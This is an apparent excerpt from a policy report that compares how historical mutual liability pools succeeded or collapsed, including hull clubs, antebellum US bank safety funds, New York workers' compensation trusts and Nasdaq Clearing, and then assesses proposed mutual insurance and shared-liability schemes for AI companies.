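Groups can also repay well when monitoring is impossible. In *Group size and social ties in microfinance institutions*, Abbink, Irlenbusch and Renner (2006) had each player invest in a risky project whose result only that player could see. Players could therefore claim to have failed and leave the others to repay the loan. Repayment was high anyway, and groups did better than individual borrowers. The experiment shows that willingness to pay a shared debt can keep losses down without monitoring, but it can't show whether people watch one another less in larger groups. In *Can group incentives alleviate moral hazard?*, Biener and colleagues (2018) studied insurance rather than loans and also stressed people's concern for one another. Companies may be less concerned for their competitors.

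### When members stop paying together

Joint liability can also turn one default into many. A borrower who can repay her own loan but not everyone else's may see no reason to repay anything if the group will lose access to credit regardless. Besley and Coate, whose model of social penalties was described earlier, also predicted this.

Giné and two co-authors found evidence in India that joint liability can lead borrowers to default when others in their group do. They studied what happened after a Muslim organisation issued a fatwa that led Muslims to default on their microfinance loans. Borrowers with loans through several groups tended to default on those from groups with more Muslims, where the remaining members would have had the most to pay. About 80 percent of groups repaid either everything or nothing, but only 20 percent of neighbourhoods did. Pressure from neighbours alone would probably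 have produced similar patterns in both, so joint liability within the groups seems to have played a part.

This wasn't a randomised trial. A solvent company is also less free to default than these borrowers were, because a pool could sue it for an unpaid call. But a company that could afford its own share might still refuse to pay if it expected the pool to collapse.

Collective punishment can make people comply, at least for a while. Karlan cites research by Eliana La Ferrara on kin groups in Ghana, which increase repayment in the short run by threatening to punish defaulters' relatives as well as the defaulters. But the threat works through families, and most people can't leave their family as easily as a company can leave a pool.

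### What would carry over to companies running AI agents

In the Philippines and Mongolia, removing joint liability may have made little difference because lenders could instead visit a market stall, take collateral or refuse the next loan. Insurers of AI agents usually know much less about their customers than those lenders did. Joint liability might therefore achieve more among AI operators than among these borrowers, if operators can judge one another's agents better than an insurer can.

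Peers would need to monitor one another cheaply. An agent's software can record every payment and message, which makes its conduct easier to observe than a borrower's business. But an insurer could read the same records, so the peers' cost advantage, which mattered in the laboratory, would have to come from their daily dealings with the agent.

The borrowers also had more opportunities to notice trouble. A missed weekly payment is a small, early warning that the whole group can see. An operator that gives its agent too much access may go years without a claim, so its peers would have to respond to risky permissions and near misses instead of losses. The Peruvian survey suggests that members overlook a lot even when they meet every week, and the companies in a pool would probably meet less often.

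Peer pressure also works more easily with loans, because a woman who has missed a payment can still make it the next week, and her neighbours can visit her until she does. In the Peruvian survey, members had spoken outside meetings with 18.5 percent of the people they believed had defaulted, compared with about 6 percent of the others who had left. Pressure cannot undo an AI agent's leak of its customers' bank details. Peers therefore have to change an operator's behaviour before the accident, and the field trials found little evidence that joint liability does this.

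Company pools would involve much more money. The women in the Philippines might have owed a few dollars for a neighbour's missed payment, while the companies in the earlier example paid $450,000 each. A larger bill would justify more monitoring, as it seems to have done at the smallest of the law firms' mutuals. But the women also risked their reputations in a community they couldn't easily leave, whereas a manager who approves an agent's permissions may have moved to another employer before anything goes wrong.

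## Why have mutual pools collapsed?

The large shipping clubs, the nuclear insurers and the law firms' mutuals have lasted for decades. Pools that collapsed had often charged too little for years and then failed to collect the difference from members, who could not or would not pay. The members had promised to cover one another's losses, but most left it to a manager or a public official to check that the pool was sound.

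### Did the hull clubs lose their best ships?

Shipowners in north-east England formed hull clubs decades before the first P&I club opened. A hull club insured the ship itself. When a member's ship sank, all the members paid, in proportion to the amounts they had insured. The first known club on the river Tyne dates from 1778. Most of the clubs that followed insured colliers, the ships that carried coal to London. Judging from the scattered figures in *Mutual marine insurance during the Industrial Revolution era* (Solar, 2024), a typical club covered roughly 70 to 120 ships.

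These owners did watch one another. Pearson and Doe (2015), in *Organizational Choice in UK Marine Insurance*, describe clubs that inspected every ship once a year and threatened to expel any owner who didn't make repairs in time. One club in South Shields accepted only ships worth at least £1,800 and paid at most £1,200 for a loss, so an owner whose ship was lost bore at least a third of its value. The Coal Trade Association's inspectors were experienced mariners with ships in the club, together with at least one shipbuilder. Colliers also made about ten voyages a year, often between the same two ports, so captains could see how other members' ships performed.

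The clubs were cheap, too. In 1810 the secretary of a London club told Parliament that losses in the previous year had cost its members a little over £5 for every £100 of cover. Lloyd's charged more than £9 for similar ships.

According to the usual account, the clubs then declined because of adverse selection. Until Parliament opened the market in 1824, only two companies could legally sell marine insurance in competition with the clubs and the individual underwriters at Lloyd's. Pearson and Doe write that the clubs often ended up with too many older ships, while newer ones went to Lloyd's and the new companies, and that some clubs closed. A legal history published by i-law likewise describes the clubs as declining once competition had improved the commercial insurers' prices and service.

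By Solar's count, the number of hull clubs on the Tyne grew from 17 or 18 in the late 1810s to between 24 and 27 in the late 1840s and 1850s. Several of the new companies did worse. One opened in 1836 and closed in 1841, reportedly because its rivals' prices were so low, and another ended in 1853 in what a director called "hopeless insolvency".

This shows that hull clubs as a group kept their business, but not that each club kept its best ships. Of the 22 hull clubs that opened on the Tyne between 1815 and 1839, only two were still running in 1858. Solar found no evidence that any of them had failed to pay, and members renewed each year, so a club could simply stop operating. Some of the good ships may also have moved between clubs. In 1839 the Equitable club accepted only ships built within the previous ten years, while the Unanimous took many older ones. Stiglitz expected borrowers to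 sort themselves by risk in a similar way.

Some members stayed for a long time. The Coal Trade Association listed 103 ships in 1828. At normal rates of loss, about 62 of them would still have been afloat in 1839, and the club still insured 41 of the original ships that year. A pool can probably keep good members if it charges them far less than anyone else would, as these clubs seem to have done.

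London's clubs were shorter-lived, most lasting only a few years, and none seems to have operated in the late 1830s or for most of the 1840s. The best-documented failure of mutual insurance in this period was at London's Indemnity Marine company, which its promoters set up in 1824 as a mix of a mutual and an investor-owned company. Shareholders had to insure with it. Its managers found it hard to vet the people who applied for shares, and knew much less about them than a committee on the Tyne, which could inspect an applicant's ship and ask around about the owner. Some shareholders went bankrupt, losses at sea rose, and the company had to demand more money from the rest. In 1827 a new chairman blamed the mutual element and ended the obligation to insure. The company recovered, and by 1832 it sold more insurance than one of the two old chartered companies.

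### Banks that could close one another

American banks provide a better test because six states set up schemes between 1829 and 1858 to share the cost of bank failures, and their rules differed. At the time, banks made many of their loans in their own paper notes, which people used as money. If a bank failed, anyone holding its notes could lose money.

New York tried the idea first. It came from Joshua Forman, a Syracuse businessman who had read that merchants licensed to trade with foreigners in Canton were liable for one another's debts. According to FDIC (2024), a history from the federal agency that insures American bank deposits, Forman argued that banks shared the exclusive right to issue paper money and so should be jointly liable for it.

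Under New York's Safety Fund, however, each bank had little liability for the others' failures. A member paid half a percent of its capital each year until it had paid 3 percent. If failures drained the fund, members had to refill it, but at no more than half a percent a year. A bank with $200,000 of capital therefore never owed more than $1,000 in any year, no matter how many other banks failed.

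Indiana, by contrast, had no fund. If a failed bank's assets and its shareholders' contributions didn't cover its debts within a year, the other members had to pay the shortfall. If 20 banks belonged to the group and one failed with a $300,000 shortfall, each of the other 19 would owe about $15,800 under an equal split. Ohio and Iowa combined the two methods. Healthy banks paid a failed bank's noteholders immediately, then recovered what they could from a fund that members had paid into before opening.

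The table draws on the FDIC's history and on Golembe and Warburton's *Insurance of Bank Obligations in Six States During the Period 1829–1866* (1958), the most detailed study of these schemes.

| | New York, 1829–66 | Indiana, 1834–65 | Ohio, 1845–66 | Iowa, 1858–65 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What a member owed | At most 0.5% of its capital a year | Its share of any shortfall, with no set limit | 10% of its notes in advance, plus special levies | 12.5% of its notes in advance, plus special levies |
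| Who supervised | State commissioners; until 1837 the banks chose two of the three | A board with one director from each bank, plus a president and four directors chosen by the legislature | A board with one member from each bank, plus a president it chose from outside | A board with one director from each bank, plus three chosen by the legislature |
| Inspections of each bank | Three a year until 1843, then only on suspicion | Two a year | Usually one a year | Usually two a year |
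| Power over a member | Could ask a court to stop a bank that was insolvent or had broken the law | Could close a bank for mismanagement | Could close a bank that disobeyed an order, or make it shrink | Could close a bank that disobeyed an order, or make it shrink |
| Members that failed | 17 | None | 4 | None |

New York inspected its banks most often and had by far the most failures. Its commissioners could examine a reckless bank three times a year, but they could do little to stop it while it remained solvent and within the law. Indiana's board had a legal duty to suspend any bank that was "mismanaging its affairs" in a way that endangered the others, and the bank could not appeal.

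The Indiana group was also smaller, with never more than 20 members, whereas New York's had 91 at its peak in 1839. So each Indiana bank bore a larger share of the losses from any failure, and it had its own director on the board that could prevent one. According to the FDIC's history, supervision was stricter in Indiana, Ohio and Iowa because the banks knew they would bear the cost if it was lax.

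### How New York's Safety Fund ran out of money

During the panic of 1837, New York's comptroller kept four troubled banks open by using the Safety Fund to redeem their notes. Golembe and Warburton trace the difficulties of the three banks in Buffalo to unsafe banking and violations of the law.

The rescue didn't reform the three banks, which all failed in 1840 and 1841. Their creditors' claims on the fund totaled about $1.5 million, more than half of everything it ever paid to the creditors of failed banks. The City Bank of Buffalo reported $269,000 of notes in circulation when it failed in February 1840, but the fund eventually redeemed $317,000. Golembe and Warburton note that some banks had fraudulently issued notes and left them off their books. Regular inspections had evidently failed to stop this.

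Eight more banks failed between 1840 and 1842, during a long depression. Claims from all eleven failed banks reached about $2.7 million, but the fund had held only about $379,000 on average in the years when it had money available. Creditors had to wait until the state issued bonds to pay them, and the last of them got their money in 1851. Some had probably sold their claims for less than they were worth.

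The surviving banks' yearly payments then went to repaying the bonds, leaving nothing for the creditors of four banks that failed in 1854 and 1857. When the fund could finally pay them in 1866, creditors presented only about $75,000 of the $150,000 still outstanding. Most of the rest were probably notes that their holders had thrown away as worthless. The Safety Fund failed as insurance because people who held a failed bank's notes needed the money at once, even though on paper it met every claim and finished with a surplus of $13,000.

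Members had meanwhile been leaving the fund. From 1838 New York allowed "free banks", which guaranteed their notes by depositing bonds or mortgages with the state and did not belong to the fund. As members' charters expired, many reorganised as free banks, and by 1865 only two members remained. Sound banks had a good reason to leave, because those that stayed were paying for the failures of 1840 to 1842, but the records don't show that the safest banks left first.

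Michigan copied New York's scheme in 1836, including the three inspections a year, and all but one of the member banks closed within three years. The fund had collected about $3,000, spent it all on running costs, and owed more than $1 million, so creditors received nothing from it. Better monitoring might have saved some of these banks, but no fund that small could have survived a depression in its second year.

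### How much did mutual control matter?

Indiana's banks went through the same panic and depression as New York's when their scheme was only a few years old, so bad luck can't fully explain the difference between the two states. One Indiana bank got into serious trouble, and the others apparently lent it money to keep it open. Golembe and Warburton found it hard to attribute Indiana's success to anything but excellent supervision.

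In a 1990 comparison of the state schemes, the economist Charles Calomiris also found that privately run mutual guarantees, in which banks monitored one another, were generally better than state-run funds at controlling moral hazard and preventing failures. Weber (2011), in *Bank Liability Insurance Schemes Before 1865*, attributes this pattern to whether members had both a strong incentive to restrain one another and the power to do it. New York's banks had little of either. Weber found that the evidence on bank failures and banks' asset losses fits this explanation.

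Ohio's record is more mixed. One member failed in 1852 because of embezzlement, and three more failed in 1854 because their assets had lost value. Noteholders lost nothing, because the other banks paid. Ohio's board also made healthy banks support ailing ones several times, and no member failed in the panic of 1857. New York had tried rescues too, and those in Buffalo were expensive. Ohio's board could order a rescued bank to issue fewer notes or reduce its debts, which may be why its rescues turned out better. Iowa's clean record is weaker evidence, since its scheme lasted only seven years and the economy was mostly healthy.

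The economist James Hartley argues that a closer look at Indiana, Ohio and Iowa contradicts claims that the mutual guarantees worked. Goodspeed (2017), in *Liability Insurance, Extended Liability, Branching, and Financial Stability*, objects that states with different banking rules probably differed in other ways too. To reduce this problem, Goodspeed compared banks in neighbouring counties on opposite sides of a state border.

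The results go against Calomiris. The longer a county had been under a mutual guarantee, the more likely its banks were to fail. This was true in ordinary years for guarantees that covered all debts, which only Indiana had, and in crises for guarantees that covered only notes, as in Ohio and Iowa. Banks under long-running mutual guarantees also held smaller reserves, and their depositors withdrew more in the panic of 1857.

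The finding about failures is hard to reconcile with Indiana, where no member bank failed. Nonmember banks may explain the discrepancy. Golembe and Warburton count 70 cases of Indiana banks in serious difficulty, and 69 involved nonmembers. If Goodspeed's county figures include those banks, they may be poor evidence of how members behaved. They would still suggest that risky banking can continue near a well-run pool. The finding about reserves is more troubling for the mutual guarantees, because a bank that expects help from its peers has less reason to keep its own cash.

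The case for mutual control rests heavily on one state, Indiana. Its banks formed a small group with unlimited liability, a board seat for each bank and the power to close a member. Because they had all of these features at once, nobody can tell from their record which mattered most.

### Employers who owed everything and checked little

Unlimited liability alone led to little monitoring among employers in New York in the 2000s. Instead of buying workers' compensation insurance, which pays employees who are injured on the job, employers in similar businesses could form a group trust and share the cost of claims. Big I New York, a trade group for insurance agents, explains that each employer accepted joint liability for every other business in its trust and for those in other trusts.

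Fifteen trusts became insolvent in 2007 and 2008 with a combined deficit of $498 million, according to PropertyCasualty360 (2010), an insurance news site. They had greatly underestimated the cost of injuries and had not set aside enough money to pay for them. Insurance agents say they had warned their clients about the liability, but a critic in InsuranceNewsNet's *Companies Ignored N.Y. Brokers' Group Self-Insurance Trusts Risk Warnings* said that "companies took the cheapest insurance out there".

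A trust can look healthy while it is failing. Suppose 100 employers each pay $50,000 a year, $5 million in total, and each year's injuries will eventually cost $6 million. The trust has plenty of cash at first because an injured worker may draw benefits for many years. After five years it is $5 million short, and each employer owes another $50,000. If 40 of them have gone out of business by then, the other 60 owe about $83,000 each.

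Members could have spotted this only by examining the trust's estimates of future claims, not by visiting one another's workplaces. They had a reason not to ask, since an honest estimate would have raised their bills immediately. The evidence that they didn't monitor one another is indirect, but few of them seem to have looked closely at the liability they were taking on.

Outside administrators ran the trusts, and one administrator could run several. Insurance Journal (2010) reports that the failure of a major administrator helped lead the state to set up a task force in 2008. An administrator could attract more employers by quoting low prices, and it would be years before anyone found out they were too low.

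The shortfall then affected people outside the failed trusts. PropertyCasualty360 (2008) reported that in June 2008 the state's Workers' Compensation Board, which was handling the trusts' claims, expected to run out of cash within months. The Business Council, which represents New York employers, opposed any plan to make other businesses pay, because the cost might bankrupt some of them too. It wanted the state to collect aggressively from the failed trusts' members first.

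The task force concluded in 2010 that the risks of group trusts outweighed the benefits. In the meantime, it wanted officials to step in sooner when a trust was short of money, so they could collect from members in time (PropertyCasualty360, 2010). Joint liability is worth less the longer a pool waits to use it, because more members will have closed or run short of money. The governor proposed a bill that would let a private trust continue only if it could post security for its debts, as a self-insured employer must. The bill's supporters expected very few trusts to qualify.

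The trade association for self-insured employers called this an overreaction to the negligence of some trusts. It had a point, because many trusts appeared sound. Insurance Journal's *Not All N.Y. Workers' Compensation Self-Insurance Trusts are in Trouble* (2008) reports that officials had closed 14 trusts and questioned the finances of 22, but had found no funding problem at 29 others. But according to WorkCompCentral, a later count found that 13 of the 35 trusts still running were underfunded.

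### A P&I club that could not collect

The South of England club, a P&I club registered in Bermuda, began trading in 2004. It was independent of the large clubs that share one another's claims. Like them, it made calls on its members, and by July 2011 it was having trouble with those calls.

The Bermuda Monetary Authority, the local insurance regulator, decided that the club was insolvent because it could not realistically collect a call of $31 million, TradeWinds reported. A mutual that counts unpaid calls as assets can look solvent even if its members won't pay them. The club's auditors, KPMG, raised the alarm. A court put the club into provisional liquidation on October 12 and confirmed the decision on November 22, according to Bernews' *BMA Wins Case For Insurer's Liquidation* (2011). The regulator had also objected to how the club was run.

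Some shipowners and accident victims lost money in the collapse. The shipowners had presumably paid for cover that no longer existed. An owner who doubts that a club will survive has little reason to pay a late call. The borrowers in India similarly defaulted when others in their groups did. Large clubs reduce this danger by charging members who leave and by buying reinsurance, so they rarely need to make a very large call.

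Members of a small club may also be unable to find out how it is doing. British Steamship, another P&I club registered in Bermuda, had no approved auditor and produced no audited accounts, according to The Royal Gazette's *Regulators put P&I club into liquidation*. It filed no annual returns for 2019, 2020 or 2021. According to a notice from the Bermuda Monetary Authority (2023), this prevented even the regulator from working out the club's financial position. A shipowner with one or two vessels in the club had little chance of doing so. A court ordered the club's closure in October 2022.

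### One trader's loss at Nasdaq Clearing

The members of a clearing house also share losses, although they trade with one another rather than insure one another. A clearing house stands between buyers and sellers and completes a deal if one side can't pay. Each member deposits margin, money to cover its own possible losses, much like a retention paid in advance. Members also contribute to a default fund, which covers any part of a loss that exceeds the margin of the member that caused it.

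Einar Aas, a Norwegian who traded alone, was a member of Nasdaq Clearing's commodities market and had bet heavily on the gap between Nordic and German electricity prices. In September 2018 the gap widened sharply, and on September 11 Nasdaq declared him in default. His deposits fell €114 million short of covering his losses. Nasdaq paid the first €7 million of the shortfall, and the other members' default fund paid the remaining €107 million.

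The members then had two business days to refill the fund or go into default themselves, as Buli reported for Reuters. They met the deadline, at an average of about €650,000 for each of the 166 members, though actual contributions varied. The pool didn't collapse, and most of its members could evidently afford the bill. It also had further commitments to draw on. Figures from earlier that year showed members committed to €133 million for a first default and the same amount again for later ones, according to Clarus' *Default at Nasdaq Clearing*.

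A saving of €650,000 would have paid for a good deal of monitoring, but other members would have needed to know Aas's whole portfolio to tell that his deposit was too small. The clearing house calculates this deposit, called margin, from everything a member has bought and sold through it. Rival traders don't normally show one another their positions, so the other members had to rely on Nasdaq.

Sweden's financial regulator found that Nasdaq had miscalculated the margin and set too low a standard for members' finances and operations, according to The TRADE's *Nasdaq Clearing fined $36 million in Sweden for trader default*. Nasdaq had only €7 million of its own money at stake, about 6 percent of the €114 million. The regulator fined it 300 million Swedish kronor, roughly €30 million, so the fine cost Nasdaq about four times as much as the default.

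Higher margin would have protected the other members, but they would have had to pay it too. Clarus points out that most members wouldn't want margin high enough to make the default fund unnecessary, because trading would become more expensive for everyone. The New York employers faced a similar choice between low prices now and a possible bill later, although the traders at least had a limit on what they could owe.

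Other members might have defaulted too. Many had losses larger than their margin during the same period, according to FX Markets' *Nasdaq default came at time of mass margin breaches*, but unlike Aas, they could cover the difference. If several large members had run out of money together, the survivors would have had to pay much more within the same two days.

### Causes the failures share

In the table, "unclear" means that the available accounts don't settle the point.

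| Pool | Prices or deposits too low | Safe members left | Correlated losses | Members couldn't pay late calls | Managers whom members didn't check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hull clubs on the Tyne | No sign of it | Disputed | Yes, storms, but the clubs survived them | No sign of it | No, shipowners ran them |
| New York's Safety Fund | Yes | Many members left; unclear if they were the safest | Yes, in the depression of 1840–42 | Not tested, because the law capped payments | Largely, since the state took over supervision in 1837 |
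| New York's workers' compensation trusts | Yes | Unclear | Unclear | Yes, at least in part | Yes |
| South of England P&I club | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Yes, a $31 million call | Probably |
| Nasdaq Clearing | Yes | No sign of it | Partly | No, they refilled the fund | Yes |

Peer monitoring as economists usually describe it would have prevented only some of these failures. It might have caught the Buffalo banks, whose own conduct was the problem. The workers' compensation trusts failed because of bad estimates in their accounts, which members could not have discovered by inspecting one another. A pool therefore needs someone to check its managers as well as its members, and the members of these pools had the same reasons to leave that job to others. Indiana's banks avoided the problem by sitting on the board, which is easier for 20 banks than for hundreds of employers.

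We can't tell from these cases how often pools fail, because ordinary pools leave few records. A collapse produces court rulings, liquidators' reports and newspaper stories, and a famous survivor may commission its own history. No British hull club from before 1855 left an archive, so Solar had to reconstruct most of them from newspapers and trade directories. Some may have failed unrecorded, and others may have worked well for decades before closing when their members retired. The 29 New York trusts with no funding problem attracted far less attention than the ones that collapsed. This bias affects the bank schemes least, because Golembe and Warburton studied all six states that tried one, including Michigan, where almost every member closed.

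## What pools have been proposed for AI companies, and how would they create monitoring?

No mutual liability pool for AI companies seems to be operating as of December 2026, but three proposals describe one in some detail. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) would make the leading AI developers pay for a rival's catastrophe when the rival can't. Afroze would make companies that sell or use AI in the same sector share the cost of its failures. Trout would require the leading developers to insure against catastrophes, preferably through a mutual insurer they own.

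| | Friedman | Afroze | Trout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | The leading developers | Vendors of AI systems and the operators that use them, with one pool for each sector | A few leading developers |
| Must they join? | Yes | Yes, above a certain size | They must insure, but need not form a mutual |
| What triggers payment | Catastrophic damage that the responsible developer can't pay for | Harm from a member's AI system, without proof of fault | A catastrophe of a kind named in the law |
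| What determines each member's payment | Its estimated riskiness | How much it uses AI, and its safety practices | Its risk and how active it is |
| Inspection powers | None in the law itself, but developers could agree on some | The pool's managers assess members and can suspend their cover | The mutual sets standards and monitors its members |
| Who would do the watching | Rival developers | Professional managers, under a board that members elect | Specialist staff, with engineers on loan from developers |

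Members of the older pools mostly paid professionals to monitor them, and Afroze and Trout would keep that arrangement. Friedman's proposal relies much more on rivals monitoring each other directly.

### Paying for a rival's catastrophe

Friedman starts from the judgment-proof problem, which is that a company may be unable to pay for all the harm it causes. Hurricane Katrina did an estimated $125 billion of damage, and no AI developer could be sure of being able to pay for a disaster on that scale. Developers are also racing one another, so one that slows down to improve safety may lose customers and investors to its rivals.

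Friedman's proposal would require the other leading AI developers to pay any damages that the developer responsible for the harm could not. It is modeled on state guaranty funds, which pay an insolvent insurer's customers by charging the remaining insurers. Suppose there are five leading developers, and one causes $50 billion of damage but can pay only $20 billion. The other four would owe the remaining $30 billion, or $7.5 billion each if they are equally risky.

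The four peers would probably not count as equally risky. Friedman suggests a formula that accounts for a developer's computing power, model size and AI revenue. If the formula rated one of them twice as risky as each of the others, that developer would owe $12 billion and the others $6 billion each.

These measures reflect how much AI a developer builds and sells, but they are a poor guide to how carefully it works. A developer that doubled its safety testing would owe the same share as before, while one that trained a smaller model would owe less, even if it had also cut its testing. A better formula could include the results of safety audits, but someone would have to carry them out.

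In *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs*, Friedman expects developers to arrange the monitoring themselves. Once they were exposed to one another's failures, they might agree to outside audits, share safety tools, or set up a mutual like those of the large law firms. Friedman explains that the law would leave the choice of methods to developers because they know more than regulators and can act faster.

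But a developer might refuse to let its rivals inspect it. The rivals couldn't expel it, because the law would make it a member, and Friedman's proposal gives them no power to fine it or close it down. Indiana's nineteenth-century banks had much the same liability, but they also had a board that could close a badly run member bank.

Friedman acknowledges that the scheme also depends on courts holding developers liable. In *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, Eastland (2026) reports that the Trump administration has embraced legal liability as a way to enforce AI safety, but expects conflict over who will pay.

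### When should the peers start to pay?

Friedman's main safeguard against moral hazard is an exhaustion threshold, under which peers pay nothing until the responsible developer has spent everything it can. In the example, that developer loses its $20 billion with or without the scheme, so it has as much reason to be careful as before.

But under this threshold, a developer must fail before anyone helps it. Friedman worries that the developer might have been close to a safety breakthrough, or that less scrupulous companies might buy its technology and hire its staff. The law could instead make peers pay above a fixed sum, or once the developer had paid a set percentage of what it could afford. It could also let an official decide when peers must pay, or keep exhaustion as the rule and allow exceptions.

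The developers that seemed most important would probably get the exceptions, and they may also be able to do the most harm. A developer that expected an exception would have less reason to be careful. Friedman also suggests treating the peers' money as a loan, which seems a better solution. The developer could keep operating and would still pay the full bill, as long as it earned enough to repay the loan.

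Friedman also argues that any remaining moral hazard could be useful, because developers have more reason to put pressure on a peer if they believe it has become more reckless. To test this, suppose a precaution costs a developer $15 million a year and lowers the yearly chance of the $50 billion disaster by a tenth of a percentage point, which prevents an average of $50 million of damage a year. The table shows who gains from the precaution.

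| Rule | The developer saves | Each of its four peers saves | The victims save | Does the developer take the precaution unprompted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shared liability | $20 million | Nothing | $30 million | Yes |
| Peers pay once the developer's $20 billion has run out | $20 million | $7.5 million | Nothing | Yes |
| Peers pay everything above $5 billion | $5 million | $11.25 million | Nothing | No |

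Friedman is right that a lower threshold gives the peers a stronger motive to monitor, since it increases what each of them saves by half. But it also leaves the developer with no financial reason to take the precaution, so successful monitoring would only get the developer to do what it would have done anyway under the higher threshold. The total saving is $50 million in both cases, but lowering the threshold shifts some of it from the developer, which controls the precaution, to peers that would have to persuade the developer to take it.

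A better argument for shared liability is that it gives peers a reason to help pay for precautions the developer wouldn't take alone. Suppose another precaution prevents just as much damage but costs $35 million. The developer saves only $20 million by taking it, so it won't pay the full cost. If each of the four peers contributed $4 million, the developer would pay $19 million and all five would save money. Without shared liability, only the victims would gain from helping to pay, and they don't know who they are until after the disaster.

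This works only up to the amount the whole group can pay, because any further harm costs its members nothing. Friedman mentions an estimate that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion, and five developers together could not pay for a disaster of that size.

### Compulsory pools for each sector

Afroze would start with separate pools for finance, healthcare and human resources. A company might have to join if it used AI to make more than 10,000 employment decisions a year, or sold systems that processed more than 100,000 credit applications. Each pool would include both vendors and operators.

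Someone harmed by a hiring system would claim directly from the pool, without having to show whether the vendor or the employer was at fault. The pool might pay a fixed amount for some injuries. After paying a claim, it would try to recover the money from any member at fault, such as an employer that had skipped a required human review or a vendor that had hidden a known flaw.

The pools would cover large claims in layers, as the shipowners' clubs do. The sector's own pool might pay the first $50 million, all the sector pools would share the next $450 million, and reinsurers would cover losses above $500 million. If a diagnostic system caused $800 million of harm to patients, the healthcare pool would pay $50 million, the three sector pools would split $450 million, and reinsurers would pay $300 million. With 300 members in each pool and equal splits, each healthcare member would pay about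 $667,000 and each finance member $500,000. A bank would therefore pay three-quarters as much as a hospital, even though it had almost no chance of noticing the failure.

The hospitals wouldn't have much reason to monitor one another either. An inspection that lowered the yearly chance of this disaster by a tenth of a percentage point would save each healthcare member about $667 a year. In a pool of this size, sharing the loss mostly weakens the incentive to take care, although Afroze suggests that the shipowners' clubs avoid moral hazard because everyone pays for a big loss.

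The pool's managers would have to do most of the monitoring. They would charge less to members that adopted practices such as regular bias audits and human oversight, using a published formula so that a company could work out how much each improvement would save it. They could also suspend the cover of a member that fell short.

Suspension from a pool would be a strong penalty if the law prohibited companies from using AI without cover, because a suspended hospital would have to switch its system off. If the law let the hospital keep using the system without cover, the penalty would be weaker, and patients harmed during the suspension might have no pool to claim from.

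The mixed membership of Afroze's pool has one advantage over a pool of rivals. A hospital that uses a vendor's system every day may notice its errors long before another vendor could, and can report them without revealing its own trade secrets. A hospital that depends on the vendor might hesitate to complain. But once a patient has made a claim, the hospital and the vendor each have a reason to give the pool evidence against the other, because the pool will try to recover its money from whichever was at fault.

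### A mutual for the leading developers

Trout thinks that a broad requirement to buy AI insurance would do little good. If thousands of companies each had to carry $100 million of cover, insurers would compete on price and mostly wait to learn about the risks from claims. They would exclude catastrophes if they could. The largest developers would insure themselves through captives, subsidiaries that insure only their parent company. A captive would do little to restrain a reckless parent, because the parent controls it.

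Trout would instead require only a few leading developers to carry insurance, and only against specified catastrophes. Each would need at least about $2 billion of cover. The policy could not exclude failures of critical infrastructure, harm from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or breakdowns caused by the widespread use of AI agents. A developer could not meet the requirement with a captive, which is an insurer owned by the company it insures.

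Ordinary insurers probably couldn't supply this. After talking to some of them, Trout expects that a few might sell cover of up to a few hundred million dollars, at a yearly price of 6 to 10 percent of the maximum payout. The market would probably fail much above $500 million. At those rates, $2 billion of cover would cost $120 million to $200 million a year, while the same amount of cover against cyberattacks would typically cost $1 million to $10 million.

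Trout wants this gap to push developers into forming a mutual. If they didn't, the government could force insurers to provide the cover through a joint underwriting association, which would probably charge more. A mutual would return any surplus to its members. It would also be the only insurer of these risks, so it wouldn't lose members to a less demanding competitor, and it would keep more of the benefit of any safety research it paid for.

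In a later essay, *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, Trout (2026) adds that a mutual could use peer pressure and would be able to resist any one member, because no single developer would control its board. In a mutual of five, however, three members could outvote the other two.

The size of the cover affects how much members would gain from one another's precautions. If five developers split a $2 billion claim equally, each would pay $400 million. A precaution that lowered the yearly chance of the claim by a tenth of a percentage point would then save each peer an average of $400,000 a year, compared with $7.5 million in the example of Friedman's scheme. Some developers could also pay much of a $2 billion claim themselves, as Anthropic's copyright settlement shows. The mutual would weaken such a developer's existing reason to be careful, and would have to make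 up for that before it made the developer more careful overall.

Trout therefore relies more on other reasons for carelessness, such as competition and overconfidence. Each developer also bears the full cost of safety research that its rivals can copy. Friedman's scheme covers losses larger than a developer can pay. A law could combine the two proposals, and Friedman notes that insurance would raise the size of loss at which peers begin to pay.

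Trout, Rune Kvist and Rajiv Dattani developed the idea of a mutual in *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (September 2026). Their mutual would enforce standards, pool safety research and have peers review incidents. They argue that courts are slow and that most lawsuits end in settlements written by lawyers, without an expert investigation of what went wrong.

The Hugging Face break-in shows why such reviews might be useful. According to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, California officials said the incident fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. OpenAI notified the European authorities, but European rules don't require an independent investigation. A mutual could require members to cooperate with a review as a condition of cover, and engineers from other developers would understand the system better than most investigators.

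They would also learn how a competitor builds and tests its models. If the victims' lawyers could obtain the review, a frank account of the developer's mistakes might increase the damages the mutual had to pay. The mutual would then have a reason to keep the review vague, unless the law barred its use in court or required its publication anyway.

Trout, Dattani and Kvist have a commercial interest in this debate because they all work for AIUC, which insures AI agents. Kvist is its chief executive and Dattani is a co-founder. In *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, they describe AIUC as developing the standards, audits and risk models that insurers need. A mutual might buy these services or compete with AIUC's own policies, but compulsory insurance would probably be good for AIUC's business.

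*Reinsuring AI* (Stetler, 2025) suggests an industry-run pool only for recurring, non-catastrophic losses. The pool would sit between compulsory private insurance and federally backed reinsurance for the worst disasters. Members would learn more about one another from frequent small claims than from years without any claim. But they would have less reason to worry about the largest disasters, because the government would bear much of the cost.

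An insurance scheme can also use rivals' knowledge without making them pay for one another. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposed that the government insure developers for a fee that reflected their risk. The government would estimate that risk by surveying experts, including the developers. To encourage honesty, it would use the Bayesian Truth Serum, a scoring method that rewards answers that turn out to be more common than respondents predicted. However, a developer could benefit from a rival's higher fee, so the reward for honesty would have to exceed that benefit.

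### Would insurers make AI companies safer?

The strongest criticism of these proposals comes from the history of cyber insurance. In October 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security held a meeting of experts on how to help the market grow. Supporters hoped insurers would use claims to learn which security measures worked, then offer discounts to customers that used them. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) argue in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* that this never happened. Insurers mostly sent out long questionnaires and set prices by a company's revenue and industry, so a company that improved its security saw little change in its premium. In 2019 and 2020 a surge in ransomware took insurers by surprise, and they doubled or tripled many customers' premiums.

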